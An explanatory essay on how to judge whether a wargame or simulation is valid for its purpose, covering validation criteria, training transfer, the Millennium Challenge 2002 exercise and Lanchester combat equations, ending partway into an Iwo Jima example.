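# How to judge whether a wargame or simulation is valid for its purpose

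## What makes a wargame or simulation valid

A simulation is a simplified model that people run to see how a situation might unfold. A wargame is a simulation of conflict in which people take the opposing sides and make the decisions. Armed forces have used wargames for centuries to train officers and to find the faults in a plan before an enemy does, and railways, business schools and emergency services use similar exercises. All of these tools leave out most of the real world. A simulation or wargame is valid if what it omits or gets wrong does not matter for how people will use the results.

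The field has no agreed way to judge whether a wargame or simulation is valid. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, then head of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, complained that there were no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a flawed one. *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames* (2023), a survey of the research literature, found few papers and no universal method of analysis. But the field does have concepts, many from the 1960s and 1970s, that are good enough to build a set of checks on.

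### The basic terms

A model is any simplified representation of a thing, such as a chart that gives the position, speed and fuel of every ship in a fleet. *The Debriefing of Research Games*, by van den Hoogen, Lo and Meijer, borrows a definition of simulating as driving a model with suitable inputs and observing the outputs. A programmer who moves those ships forward hour by hour, under fixed orders, to see when they run out of fuel is running a simulation with no human player.

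The usual definition of "wargame" comes from Peter Perla's 1990 book *The Art of Wargaming*. A wargame in his sense involves no actual military forces, which rules out a field exercise with real tanks. The players' decisions must also change events, and events must change what the players face next. Suppose Blue, the side whose plan is under study, sends its carriers north. Its opponent, Red, finds them, and Blue must now choose between withdrawing and fighting. A computer program that plays out the battle by itself is therefore not a wargame. Rubel adds that a round-table discussion that produces only opinions is not one either. *Positioning Game Science for Gaming and Simulation* (Meijer, Lukosch and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a game becomes a simulation with no actors if its participants lose their freedom to choose.

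An umpire, which may be a person, a rulebook or an AI system, decides what each move achieves. For example, if Red fires four missiles at a Blue destroyer, the umpire might consult a table of hit probabilities, roll a die and rule that the destroyer sinks.

Two more terms, AI agent and sandbox, come from software testing. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. To repair a faulty program, for example, it opens the files, edits them and runs the tests. A sandbox is a contained computer environment for testing an agent. One example is a copy of a company's network with invented staff and e-mail and no connection to the outside. A sandbox is also a simulation, with the agent in the role of a player.

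### Verification, validation and fidelity

Verification is checking that a simulation runs as its designers specified, and validation is checking that it represents the real situation accurately enough for a stated use. *Fidelity, Verifiability, and Validity of Simulation* (Feinstein and Cannon, 2001) repeats the engineers' formula that validation is about having built the right model and verification is about having built the model right. Suppose the designers' combat table gives an anti-ship missile an 80 per cent chance of a hit, but the real missile hits 40 per cent of the time. If the umpire applies the table correctly at every shot, the game will pass verification, but it will fail validation for any use that depends on how many ships survive.

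Rubel gives the opposite case, in which an umpire looks up an engagement in the wrong weapons table. The game then fails verification even if the designers' numbers are correct. In both cases, a destroyer may sink for no reason that exists in the real world. An event like this, caused by a defect in the game rather than by anything the game represents, is called a game artefact. The error also affects every later decision based on the sinking.

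Fidelity differs from validity. It is how much real detail a simulation reproduces, whether or not the purpose needs that detail. The designers of the faulty table could add sea state, radar signatures and crew fatigue, and their game would be far more detailed but would still produce twice as many hits as it should. Chess and Go keep nothing of war except the conflict, yet generals have praised them as preparation for command.

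Praise from generals is weak evidence, but research on training supports the same conclusion. The studies that Feinstein and Cannon review, mostly from the 1950s to the 1980s, found that higher fidelity did not produce better learning. One of them, by Martin and Waag in 1978, concluded that high fidelity can hinder learning by overstimulating novices. These results apply to learners, and a simulation meant to forecast losses may need detail that would only distract a trainee. Rubel recommends including as much fidelity as possible but leaving out factors with no clear relation to the game's purpose, since clutter can hide the relationships that the players came to see. He thinks too much detail is at least as damaging as leaving out something significant. His rule is sensible but hard to follow, because designers have to know which factors bear on the problem before anyone has played. The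 sponsor, the organisation that orders the game and will use its results, often wanted a game in order to find that out.

### How accurate is accurate enough

Rubel quotes a definition of validation from a 1979 paper on terminology by Stewart Schlesinger and colleagues, who had computer models in mind. They define validation as the "substantiation" that a model has a "satisfactory range of accuracy" within its "domain of applicability" for its "intended application". Each phrase matters, and the missile table can illustrate all of them.

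*Substantiation* means producing evidence; the designer's confidence is not enough. The *domain of applicability* is the set of conditions for which the evidence holds. If the hit rates come from trials in calm open water, nobody has yet validated the table for a fight among islands in bad weather. Every model will be off by some amount, and the *satisfactory range of accuracy* is the limit on how far. The *intended application* determines that limit. An error of ten percentage points may do no harm in a game where staff officers practise reporting losses up the chain of command, but it could ruin a game that a navy relies on to decide how many missiles to buy.

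A wargame is therefore valid only for a particular use, and a sponsor who wants to use it for something else has to validate it again. Even a single session can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Rubel points out that in games about command and control, the staffs actually pass orders and reports to each other over real equipment, and only the battle is simulated. He is willing to treat what such a game reveals about the staff work as experimental data, with the caution due to anything observed once, but he would treat what it reveals about the battle differently.

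### Raser's four criteria

Some scholars of gaming found the 1979 style of definition too narrow. Peters and colleagues objected in 1998 that it had no room for abstract or metaphorical games, and, as Roungas, Meijer and Verbraeck (2021), in *The Tacit Knowledge in Games*, recount, they went back to a broader set of criteria that Raser had put forward around 1970. There are four:

- **Psychological reality**: the degree to which the game's setting seems realistic to the players.
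- **Structural validity**: the game has the same parts in the same relations as the real system, including the actors, the equipment and the options open to them.
- **Process validity**: those parts behave and interact as their real counterparts do.
- **Predictive validity**: the simulation reproduces results that really occurred, or forecasts ones that later do.

*Assessing Gaming Simulation Validity for Training Traffic Controllers* (van Lankveld, Sehic and colleagues, 2016) applied three of these criteria to a Dutch railway simulator. ProRail, which maintains the Dutch railway and routes its trains, planned to remove 66 of the 250 track switches around Utrecht Central station and wanted its traffic controllers to practise on the new layout beforehand. Twenty-two controllers, two at a time, spent an hour handling simulated rush-hour traffic at copies of their four-screen workstations. They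 then rated 18 statements, six for each criterion, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Half of the statements concerned the task in the simulator and half its likeness to the normal workplace. The study left out predictive validity, following Peters and colleagues, who hold that a training game does not need it.

| Criterion | Mean rating, task | Mean rating, likeness to workplace |
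|---|---|---|
| Psychological reality | 3.73 | 3.11 |
| Process validity | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| Structural validity | 3.33 | 3.16 |

The simulator had no working telephone, no contact with train drivers and none of the safety actions that controllers take when something goes wrong. The controllers noticed these omissions, and several remarked on the missing safety work, but they still found the simulator fairly realistic for the task. Van Lankveld and colleagues conclude that a valid game does not require maximum fidelity.

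That is probably right, but these ratings support it only weakly. Every figure in the table is an opinion, including those for structure and process, and the controllers were rating a layout on which no real train had yet run. Nobody measured whether they routed trains better afterwards. The researchers disclose that they designed the simulator themselves and that ProRail paid for half the work. They also suspect that the criteria are not independent, because users of a simulator that has all the expected parts may not notice when those parts behave wrongly.

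Feinstein and Cannon treat plausibility and believability as perceptions of validity, not as part of it. That seems correct for a simulation without players, but a wargame's result depends on its players' decisions. Someone who finds the setting absurd will decide differently from a commander who is living through it, so how realistic the game feels to players affects the result. Roungas and colleagues similarly separate structure, process and prediction, which the formal and statistical methods of computer simulation can address, from psychological reality, which becomes an issue because people take part. The evidence for psychological reality is usually expert judgement or a questionnaire given to a handful of players.

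Hermann (1967), in *Validation problems in games and simulations*, concluded, mainly from simulations of international politics, that the experimenter's purpose, the type of criterion and the presence or absence of human participants each influence validation. Suppose a simulated crisis between two governments ends in war too often. It may still suit a lecturer who wants to show students how alliances constrain a minister, but not a ministry that wants to know whether a particular threat will lead to war. The type of criterion matters because a simulation may pass on prediction, by producing wars about as often as history does, but fail on process, because the wars follow a sequence of threats and mobilisations that no real government would follow. Participants matter because if students play the ministers, a reviewer has to ask whether students decide as ministers do, whereas if equations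 make the decisions, the reviewer can at least read them.

Raser's criteria also clarify what the more practical checks test. Comparing a simulation's outcomes, such as who wins, the losses and the time taken, with a known case tests predictive validity. Checking its dynamics, the chain of causes and effects that leads to those outcomes, mostly tests process validity. It also tests some structural validity, since a cause cannot operate in a game that lacks the part it depends on. For research games, van den Hoogen and colleagues suggest looking at behaviour that emerges from the players' interactions, such as the punctuality of a whole rail network, and asking whether the game's tipping points and critical decisions would be critical in real life. They also warn that an omission can invalidate a causal claim. An innovation may cut delays in a simplified game but have no effect on the real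 railway because of a factor the designers left out.

Information flow, meaning which participant learns what, when and how reliably, affects more than one criterion. Whether a commander can communicate with the submarine at all is a matter of structure, and whether the submarine's report takes ten minutes or arrives the next morning is a matter of process. A commander who learns everything immediately is also unlikely to feel much of the real pressure. The Utrecht simulator's information flow was deficient because its telephone was silent. This hardly mattered in an hour of light delays, but it would have been a serious fault in a game about a derailment.

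### Usefulness or correspondence

An older disagreement about what validity means underlies these criteria. Lane (1995), in *The Folding Star*, traces one side of it back to the beginnings of operational research, the discipline that applies mathematical models to practical decisions. In 1956, Russell Ackoff held that validating a model chiefly meant establishing that it represented the system under study. Usefulness also counted, but people took it so much for granted that they barely mentioned it. Feinstein and Cannon quote a later version of this view, which treats simulation models as miniature scientific theories. On this view, a model is a set of propositions about how a system works and needs the same kind of justification as any other theory.

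Rubel says that people build simplified mental models to solve problems, and that a model's validity comes from its usefulness in solving them. Meijer and colleagues similarly observe that a game often cannot be validated by the standards of analytical science, but that the same game may be very usable for people trying to redesign an organisation. They would keep both standards, analytical science and usefulness, and treat them as complementary.

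Rubel describes a homeland security game in which officials of a state emergency agency learned that they had to request federal help formally and could not expect it to arrive automatically. The lesson was useful because the game used the real federal rule, though the simulated disaster did not have to resemble a real one. If the designers had got the rule wrong, the officials would have left with a false belief and felt just as prepared. Rubel allows for this need for accuracy, since he also requires valid knowledge to have "sufficient practical correspondence" to the environment.

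A workable test of validity combines usefulness with correspondence to reality. The intended use determines which features have to correspond and how closely, and a reviewer then examines whether they do. Schlesinger and colleagues said nearly all of this in one sentence in 1979. Usefulness alone is hard to inspect, because a navy discovers how useful its game was only when it fights, and a sponsor may find a game useful because it won support for a doctrine, whether or not the doctrine works. Correspondence alone is too open-ended, because every simulation departs from reality somewhere and nobody can say which departures matter without knowing the intended use.

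The reviewer starts with the purpose, because training people, finding problems in a plan and predicting a result require different kinds of accuracy. The next step is to compare the outcomes with a known result, if one exists. This is fairly quick, and a gross mismatch may make further checks unnecessary. A match is weaker evidence, since errors can cancel out, so the reviewer then checks the dynamics that produced it. Information flow comes next, because sound dynamics still produce wrong results if Blue's commander can see what a real commander could not. The last checks cover the umpires, whose rulings can override any model, however good, and then the players, or the AI agent in their place, whose decisions the designer does not control.

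## Deciding what the game is for: training, finding problems or predicting

Many sponsors are vague about a game's purpose. An order to "explore the defence of the island" might mean training a staff, looking for weaknesses in a plan, or estimating how many missiles the defence will use. The sponsor should decide which of these it means before play starts, because a purpose written afterwards tends to be whatever the game happened to deliver.

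### The statement of use

A statement of use records the decision the game will inform, the claim about the real world that the game must support, and the error in the game that would reverse the decision. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) lists what a working group of experienced American wargamers thought influential games have in common, starting with a clearly stated purpose and a design that answers a specific question. The list does not include the error that would reverse the decision, but this is the most useful part of the statement for a reviewer, who can use it to put a number on "accurate enough".

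Suppose a navy owns 300 anti-ship missiles and is deciding whether to buy more. Its planners believe that Blue must score 80 hits to stop an invasion fleet, and the game's combat table gives each missile a 40 per cent chance of hitting. Blue then needs 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200 missiles on average, so the stock looks ample. It would be too small if the real hit rate were below 80 ÷ 300, or about 27 per cent, so the table would have to overstate the rate by about 13 percentage points or more to reverse the decision. If sea trials put the real rate between 35 and 45 per cent, the table is good enough for this decision, with some margin for bad luck. The table is not good enough if the only evidence for it is the manufacturer's brochure. The planners' estimate of 80 hits needs checking as carefully as the hit rate, because a fleet that took 120 hits to stop would use up the whole stock even at 40 per cent.

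Few claims reduce to a single break-even figure, but a reviewer can still use the statement to decide what to check. The statement might read as follows for three uses of one game about defending an island.

| Purpose | Decision | Claim the game must support | Error that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to put the game in the staff course | Officers who have played it report losses faster in live exercises | The game rewards a habit that fails on real equipment |
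| Finding problems | Whether to revise the plan before approving it | Red has a feasible way to cut off the garrison's fuel | Red's method used ships that it could not have |
| Predicting | Whether to buy more missiles | 300 missiles will be enough | The combat table overstates the hit rate by 13 points or more |

A sponsor who wants a game to serve all three purposes needs all three rows. The exercise also applies to AI agents, since a test of what an agent can do supports different claims from a test of what it tends to do.

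### Training

A training game works if practice in it improves performance on the real task. Psychologists call this effect transfer of training. Flight instructors have a measure of it called the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the hours of real practice that trainees save for each hour they spend in the simulator. If trainees with no simulator need *C* hours on the real task to reach a set standard, and trainees who first spend *S* hours in the simulator then need *R*, the ratio is (*C* − *R*) ÷ *S*.

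In an invented example, student pilots need 50 hours in the air to pass a test, but only 44 if they first spend 10 hours in a simulator. The ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. With 20 simulator hours they need 42 hours in the air, so the ratio falls to 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. If an hour of flying costs £500 and an hour in the simulator £150, the 20 hours save money overall, because £3,000 of simulator time replaces £4,000 of flying. But the second ten hours cost £1,500 and save only two hours of flying, worth £1,000, so the school should stop sooner. The ratio can also be negative. If ten hours in the simulator teach a bad habit and students then need 53 hours in the air, the ratio is −3 ÷ 10 = −0.3.

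The calculation doesn't include how real the simulator looks or what the trainees thought of it, and the Utrecht railway study collected only trainees' opinions. To work out a ratio there, researchers would have had to count the hours controllers needed to meet a standard on the new layout, and compare those who had used the simulator with those who had not. The calculation is even harder for generals, because they can't practise real wartime command in peacetime. A live exercise is the usual substitute, but it is also a simulation.

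This helps explain the evidence on fidelity. Besides the studies that found no benefit from extra realism, Feinstein and Cannon cite four, published between 1954 and 1988, in which lower fidelity helped people to learn details. They also report that Hays and Singer, who wrote a 1989 book on simulator fidelity, considered some useful features plainly unrealistic. An instructor can stop a simulator, restart it and tell the trainee what went wrong, none of which happens in a real emergency.

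Feinstein and Cannon explain part of this by distinguishing representational validity, whether a simulation represents its subject correctly, from educational validity, whether people learn the right thing from it. A business game may reproduce so many of a real market's interacting causes that students never notice how advertising affects sales. One check, which they take from a 1990 study, is whether players come to recognise and choose the promotional strategy that the game rewards. If they don't, their decisions are close to random and they are learning little from the game. This check is not enough by itself, because students may learn a game's lesson perfectly when the real market works differently, which is how a transfer ratio can become negative.

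How accurate a training game must be also depends on the kind of learning the sponsor wants. Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, distinguishes training, which instils a response already known to be correct, from education, which builds habits of mind for situations with no set answer. In training, the game's causes and effects have to be right, or it will reward the wrong response. In education, Murphy argues, it matters more that players face real opponents who want to beat them. His example is James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, who taught the Peloponnesian War with a commercial board game. Each team soon found that neither Athens nor Sparta had the resources for everything it wanted to do. Murphy even sees the lack of modern weapons as an advantage, since it makes students less likely to treat the game as a manual.

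Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, summarises a Delphi study that he wrote with Wallace and others in 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between, which shows the organisers where opinion settles. Sixteen experts in crisis exercises went through three rounds and reached consensus on 29 of 40 exercise features. They put clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing first, and they declined to endorse fidelity as essential. The study recorded sixteen people's opinions and did not measure learning, and a feature can be inessential without being harmful. Still, the result agrees with the older experiments, which used quite different methods. A sensible sponsor will spend money on realism only where the trainee's response depends on it.

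### Finding problems in a plan

A plan depends on the general claim that the enemy cannot stop our forces if they carry it out. A single feasible way to stop them is enough to refute that claim, so a game can be very useful for finding problems even when most of it is crude.

Rubel describes a joint game among the American services in which the players wanted to launch an airborne assault early in the campaign. The game revealed that none of the services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences, which means jamming or destroying the radars and missile batteries that would shoot the transports down. Rubel calls this "usable intelligence", good enough to alter budgets. The game's contribution was to prompt someone to compare the number of suitable aircraft with the number of batteries. Anyone could do that outside the game, so the sponsor could use the finding without trusting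 the game's casualty figures.

A game that reveals such a failure does not show how likely it is in a war. Suppose Red cuts off the garrison's fuel by sinking a single tanker. If a real enemy has a 10 per cent chance of choosing this attack and, having chosen it, a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, the overall chance is 3 per cent. The game shows only that neither figure is zero, so the estimates have to come from elsewhere. Playing it ten more times would not necessarily help, because a good Red team looks for weaknesses and might sink the tanker in all ten games even if most real enemies would never think of it. The gap may well be worth closing even at 3 per cent, because losing the garrison would be much worse than paying for a second tanker.

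The reviewer's main job here is to check whether each step leading to the failure could really happen. If Red found the tanker only because a display fault put it in the wrong place, the failure is an artefact of the game and the plan may be sound.

A game in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence. It shows that one group of Red players did not find a fault in the time they had, and it shows this only if they were free to exploit one. For this reason, Downes-Martin and colleagues insist that an event should not be called a wargame unless Blue can lose.

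### Predicting a result

Prediction asks the most of a simulation. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, note that validation is fairly straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, and that military planners often have neither. James Hodges and James Dewar, in a 1992 report for the American research institute RAND called *Is It You or Your Model Talking?*, were more specific. They held that nobody can validate a model for prediction unless the situation it represents meets four conditions:

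- People can observe and measure it.
- Its structure stays constant over time.
- It stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
- It allows people to collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

A ballistic model, which calculates where a shell will land, can meet all of these conditions. Observers can measure the impact point, and gravity and air resistance work the same way from year to year. The model leaves out the gunner's nationality and the politics of the war, but neither affects where the shell lands. Wind does, so a model without it fails the third condition outdoors. Gunners can fix this by adding wind to the model and then firing a few hundred rounds on a range to test it.

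A logistics model does less well. Suppose it estimates how long an armoured division will take to reach a port, load its vehicles and sail. Planners can time the trains and cranes, and exercises supply data every year. The structure holds as long as the port keeps the same berths and procedures. But the model leaves out events that would spoil the forecast, such as a dock strike or a missile attack on the port. The navy can validate the model for an unopposed move, but it has much less evidence for the same move in wartime, which is probably the case it cares about.

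All four conditions fail for a political crisis game. Historians can observe whether a crisis ended in war, but they often still argue decades later about what each leader believed at the time. Governments change and learn from the last crisis, so the structure does not stay constant. A minister's illness or an approaching election may decide the outcome without appearing in the rules. Serious crises between nuclear powers are too rare to supply ample data. Comparing the game with past crises can still expose gross faults, but it can't turn the game into a forecasting tool.

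Most military simulations are closer to the crisis game than to the shell. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, argued that the central models of combat analysis were almost entirely unvalidated and that most of them always would be, but that analysts could still use them fruitfully. The uses he considered legitimate include keeping track of large amounts of data, training people, helping the parts of an organisation to communicate, and illustrating an idea that has other support. His 1992 report with Dewar allows the same kinds of use, along with prompting people to think of new hypotheses, and none of these uses requires anyone to believe the model's output.

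Hodges's list of uses includes the *a fortiori* argument, which draws a sound conclusion from a model known to be wrong. Suppose a model of a convoy battle leaves out Red's submarines, which could only harm Blue, and Blue loses the convoy anyway. The loss figures are unreliable, but the model still supports the claim that the plan fails, because adding the submarines would not save the convoy. If Blue had won, the model would not have shown that the plan works. The argument requires every important error to favor the same side, so an analyst who had also left out Blue's allies could not make it.

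John Hanley, whose work Rubel summarises, ranks problems by their indeterminacy to explain why prediction gets harder. Indeterminacy is what nobody knows about the starting conditions or the effects of acting on them. At the lowest level there is none, and an engineer can calculate the answer. Next comes statistical indeterminacy, where the starting conditions are uncertain but the odds are known, as with a submarine that may be in any of several patches of ocean. In stochastic indeterminacy, the starting conditions are known but chance affects what each action produces, as when a missile hits or misses. Strategic indeterminacy arises when two or more players choose independently and the result depends on all their choices. At the highest level, structural indeterminacy, people understand important parts of the problem too poorly to state it in any of the other ways. They may not know what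 the enemy's leaders value, or how much time there is to respond.

War has all of these, and Rubel places it at the structural end. He therefore calls the knowledge a game produces "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and to some potential links between cause and effect. He argues that a game can never be truly predictive because too many small accidents lie beyond any commander's control, so even the right decision may end in defeat.

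There is still a case for using games to make limited predictions. Rubel allows that valid knowledge is predictive to the extent that a commander who has it will choose better than one who is guessing. He also mentions command and control experiments in which researchers ran a simple game many times and produced proper statistics on how staffs perform. Murphy goes further, arguing that games can test hypotheses as well as suggest them, though he does not expect any game to be a single source of truth. He quotes Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, as saying that after the games at the Naval War College nothing in the Pacific came as a surprise except the kamikazes.

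Nimitz's remark is weak evidence that wargames can predict. A college that plays enough games will cover most of what later happens, along with a great deal that doesn't, and an admiral looking back will remember the games that matched events. The repeated staff experiments are better evidence because they predict something narrow, such as how long a staff takes to pass on a report, and researchers can check the prediction against another staff the following month. Rubel's "never" seems right for predicting who would win a war, but too strong for questions as narrow as how long a report takes.

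### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge is the best-known case of a game whose sponsor needed it to serve two purposes. The US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. The game cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members, some as live troops and others through linked computer simulations. Its scenario was set in 2007.

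The event's main purpose was to test ideas. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was to assess whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly. Two supporting concepts mattered most for what followed. Effects-based operations meant using diplomacy, information and economic pressure as well as force to change the enemy's behaviour. Operational net assessment meant studying the enemy as a whole system and keeping the results in a database that planners could draw on. DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, an official news item published before the event began, said the Defense Department and Congress would use the data to judge how well the force was transforming.

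Millennium Challenge was also used for training. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters that it was primarily an experiment, according to the transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). But his staff had built it around an exercise because he did not want to waste troops' training time.

Nobody seems to have written a statement of use that separated the two. One for the experiment might have set out the decision, whether to build future forces around the new concepts, and the claim, that these concepts let Blue win quickly against an enemy who adapts. The error that would reverse the decision would then be a Blue victory caused by the umpires' rulings rather than by the concepts.

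#### The loss of the Blue fleet

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. After Blue sent an ultimatum that Red's government could not accept, he decided to strike first. Zenko, who interviewed most of the senior officials, describes the attack in *Millennium Challenge* (2015). Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low without radio, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The barrage overwhelmed the Aegis radar system that was supposed to track incoming missiles. Nineteen ships sank, including the aircraft carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper remembered the attack taking five or perhaps ten minutes.

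A flaw in the way the simulation's models were linked stopped Blue's defences from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but this accounted for little of the result. Van Riper (2002) records in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, written as the event was ending, that a retired naval officer reassessed the damage and struck out every hit by an air-launched missile. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list of losses.

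So checking one known fault did not overturn the sinking, and the game had worked well as a way of finding problems. But it did not estimate how often such an attack would succeed. The fleet had begun the exercise inside the Gulf, and a real admiral with the same warnings might have kept it outside. To estimate the odds, the navy would have needed other evidence, starting with trials of how many missiles Aegis could track at once.

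#### Why restoring the fleet could serve training

The paratroopers and marines waiting to make a live forced landing had a window of only 36 hours. Kernan told Zenko that he had little choice and ordered the control group, which acted as umpire, to refloat the ships. Van Riper's report describes this as a ruling in which the control group declared only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. He adds that the group worked back from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

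Restoring the fleet was reasonable for training, just as it is reasonable for a flight instructor to reset the simulator after a student crashes. Paratroopers can practise a drop even if the carrier would not have survived the week before. Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, said that everyone had learned a great lesson from losing the fleet, and after the reset his staff applied it and fended off Red's later attacks. The reset would have done harm only if Blue's officers had concluded that the first attack didn't count.

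#### Why the restored game could not confirm the concepts

Refloating the fleet need not have ruined the experiment either. If the analysts had recorded the first battle as a defeat and left Red free to fight the second, they would have had two trials instead of one. But Van Riper reports that from 29 July the exercise director bypassed him and sent instructions straight to Red's chief of staff. The control group sent messages telling Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue could not gather enough strength to take four disputed islands, the control group had Red's garrisons on two of them surrender.

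Because these interventions made it impossible for the concepts to fail, their success was not evidence that they worked. Some interventions also credited a concept with results it had not produced. Bell cited one planned raid as proof of the value of operational net assessment. According to Van Riper, the intelligence for the raid had come directly from the control group's special operations cell, and staff linked the raid to the net assessment database afterwards. Blue's missile defence also received undue credit, because Blue fired 67 more interceptors of one advanced type than it would have owned, even if the first 50 had arrived a year ahead of schedule.

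Van Riper is not a neutral witness, because he distrusted the concepts before the exercise began, and Zenko complains that most accounts tell only his side. But the command agreed with him on the central point, admitting in its final report, in a passage Zenko quotes, that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting ensured a Blue victory. It also conceded that changes to the rules of engagement may have given Blue an advantage.

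According to Zenko, officials nevertheless told the press that every major concept had been validated. Kernan was more careful at his September briefing, where he said that effects-based operations needed more work and that the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet. He was more confident about a system for planning in flight, which had kept the Blue commander in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from his aircraft, with a break of about 15 minutes when he transferred to a ship. His claim that the system worked is sound, because the aircraft, radio links and staff were all real and a scripted enemy could not have made them work. Showing that the links would survive an enemy's jamming would require separate evidence.

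Van Riper concluded that Millennium Challenge could be presented only as a training exercise that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures. That is a fair judgement on the concepts, but it leaves out the game's most valuable result, his own attack, which gave the navy a reason to find out whether a fleet in narrow waters could defend itself against many cheap weapons arriving together. Others have claimed too much for the game. The National Security Archive (2024), which publicised the release of his report, quotes its fellow Nate Jones as saying that the findings foreshadowed the challenges the United States met in Iraq in 2003, but Iraq sank no American carrier.

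## Checking outcomes against history and repeated runs

Once a sponsor has decided what a game is for, the quickest way to test it is to run it on a past battle. If the result is nowhere near the recorded losses, the game deserves little trust about the next war. A match is better but still limited evidence, because quite different models can reproduce the same battle and then predict different results for the next one. Running a game many times shows how much luck and the players' choices change the result, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the rules, because every run contains them.

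### Setting up a historical test

The reviewer should choose battles that the designers did not use to build the model, because a model with a few adjustable numbers will usually fit the battle used to set them. In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, Fain (1977) cites a study that predicted casualties in Korean War battles to within 1 to 13 per cent. She adds in a note that the analysts' way of calculating killing rates forced the model to agree with history at the beginning and end of each battle, so the method guaranteed some of the accuracy.

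The reviewer then sets the measures and tolerances from the statement of use before running anything. Suppose an army wants to use a game to estimate how many hospital beds a brigade will need. The measure is the number of wounded, and the tolerance might be 25 per cent if the army could cover a shortfall of that size from its reserves. Whether the game predicts the right winner hardly matters for this use. An analyst who picks the measures after the runs can nearly always find one that matches, and will be tempted to report the ground gained when the casualty figures were wrong.

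The last step is to run the game many times and compare the spread of results with the record. Rohrer, in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, suggests that each student in a class play the same battle alone, which quickly produces a distribution. If the real brigade had 400 wounded and 100 runs give between 350 and 450, the game matches the record well. A range of 50 to 2,000 also includes the real figure, but it is too wide to show how many hospital beds to order, so the tolerance has to limit the spread as well as the average. If the runs centre on 700 and only two come as low as 400, either the real brigade was lucky or the model produces too many casualties, and the reviewer needs to test the game against another battle to tell which. Rohrer warns that even a good match does not confirm each of the game's assumptions.

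*Ardennes campaign simulation* (1997) describes a test of this kind on a computer model of a whole theatre of war. The analysts gave the model the starting positions and strengths from the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 (the Battle of the Bulge) and calculated confidence limits for its average results. Forces in the model tended to move further than they had in the real campaign, and they lost more weapons and suffered more casualties. The analysts suggested several changes to investigate, such as slowing an attacker after a long, rapid advance. A model adjusted to fit the Ardennes would then need to be tested against a different campaign.

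Such tests are rare. Lawrence (2019), in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, says the US Army's use of the Ardennes records to check this family of models is one of the few actual validations done outside his own institute. He has an interest in the matter because he managed the project that compiled those records, but nobody seems to have produced a long list of other validations.

### Two laws that fit the same battle

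Many combat models calculate losses with equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. His square law describes aimed fire, in which soldiers can see their targets and switch to a new one after each hit. A side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*x*/d*t* = −*ay* and d*y*/d*t* = −*bx*

Here *x* and *y* are the numbers of soldiers on the two sides. Each *y* soldier puts *a* of the *x* soldiers out of action per day, and each *x* soldier puts *b* of the *y* soldiers out of action. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating from the starting strengths *x*₀ and *y*₀ gives

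*b*(*x*₀² − *x*²) = *a*(*y*₀² − *y*²)

Because the strengths are squared, doubling an army's numbers is worth as much as making each soldier four times as effective.

The linear law describes fire into an area where the enemy is hiding. The more enemies there are in the area, the more of them each volley hits, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

d*x*/d*t* = −*axy* and d*y*/d*t* = −*bxy*

The same division now gives *x*₀ − *x* = (*a*/*b*)(*y*₀ − *y*), so the two sides lose soldiers in a fixed ratio, regardless of how many they start with.

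In an invented battle, 1,000 Blue soldiers destroy a Red force of 800 and have 600 left. The square law fits perfectly if the two sides are equally effective, because 1,000² − 600² = 640,000 = 800². The linear law also fits perfectly, with a loss ratio of 0.5, because Blue loses 400 soldiers while destroying 800.

Suppose the same 1,000 Blue soldiers then meet 1,600 Red ones. Under the square law, Red wins with √(1,600² − 1,000²) ≈ 1,249 soldiers left. Under the linear law, Blue loses 0.5 × 1,600 = 800 soldiers and wins with 200 left. Blue's commander should avoid this battle if the square law holds and could accept it if the linear law does, but the result of the earlier battle gives no reason to prefer either law.

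*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) explains that older records usually give only the strengths at the beginning and end of a battle, so any one battle supports both laws equally. Analysts had to pool many battles, which meant making the "astounding assumption" that they differed only in the size of the forces.

Daily records for both sides would show whether the square or the linear law fits the invented battle. Under the square law, the ratio of Blue's loss rate to Red's starts at 0.8 and falls almost to zero by the end, while under the linear law it stays at 0.5. But Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, notes that records covering both sides over time are very rare.

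### Iwo Jima

The best-known test of the square law used daily records for only one side. American forces landed on the Japanese-held island of Iwo Jima on 19 February 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) used daily counts of Americans put ashore and American casualties. About 54,000 landed at the start, 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. Engel had only two figures for the Japanese, 21,500 at the start and roughly none after 36 days.

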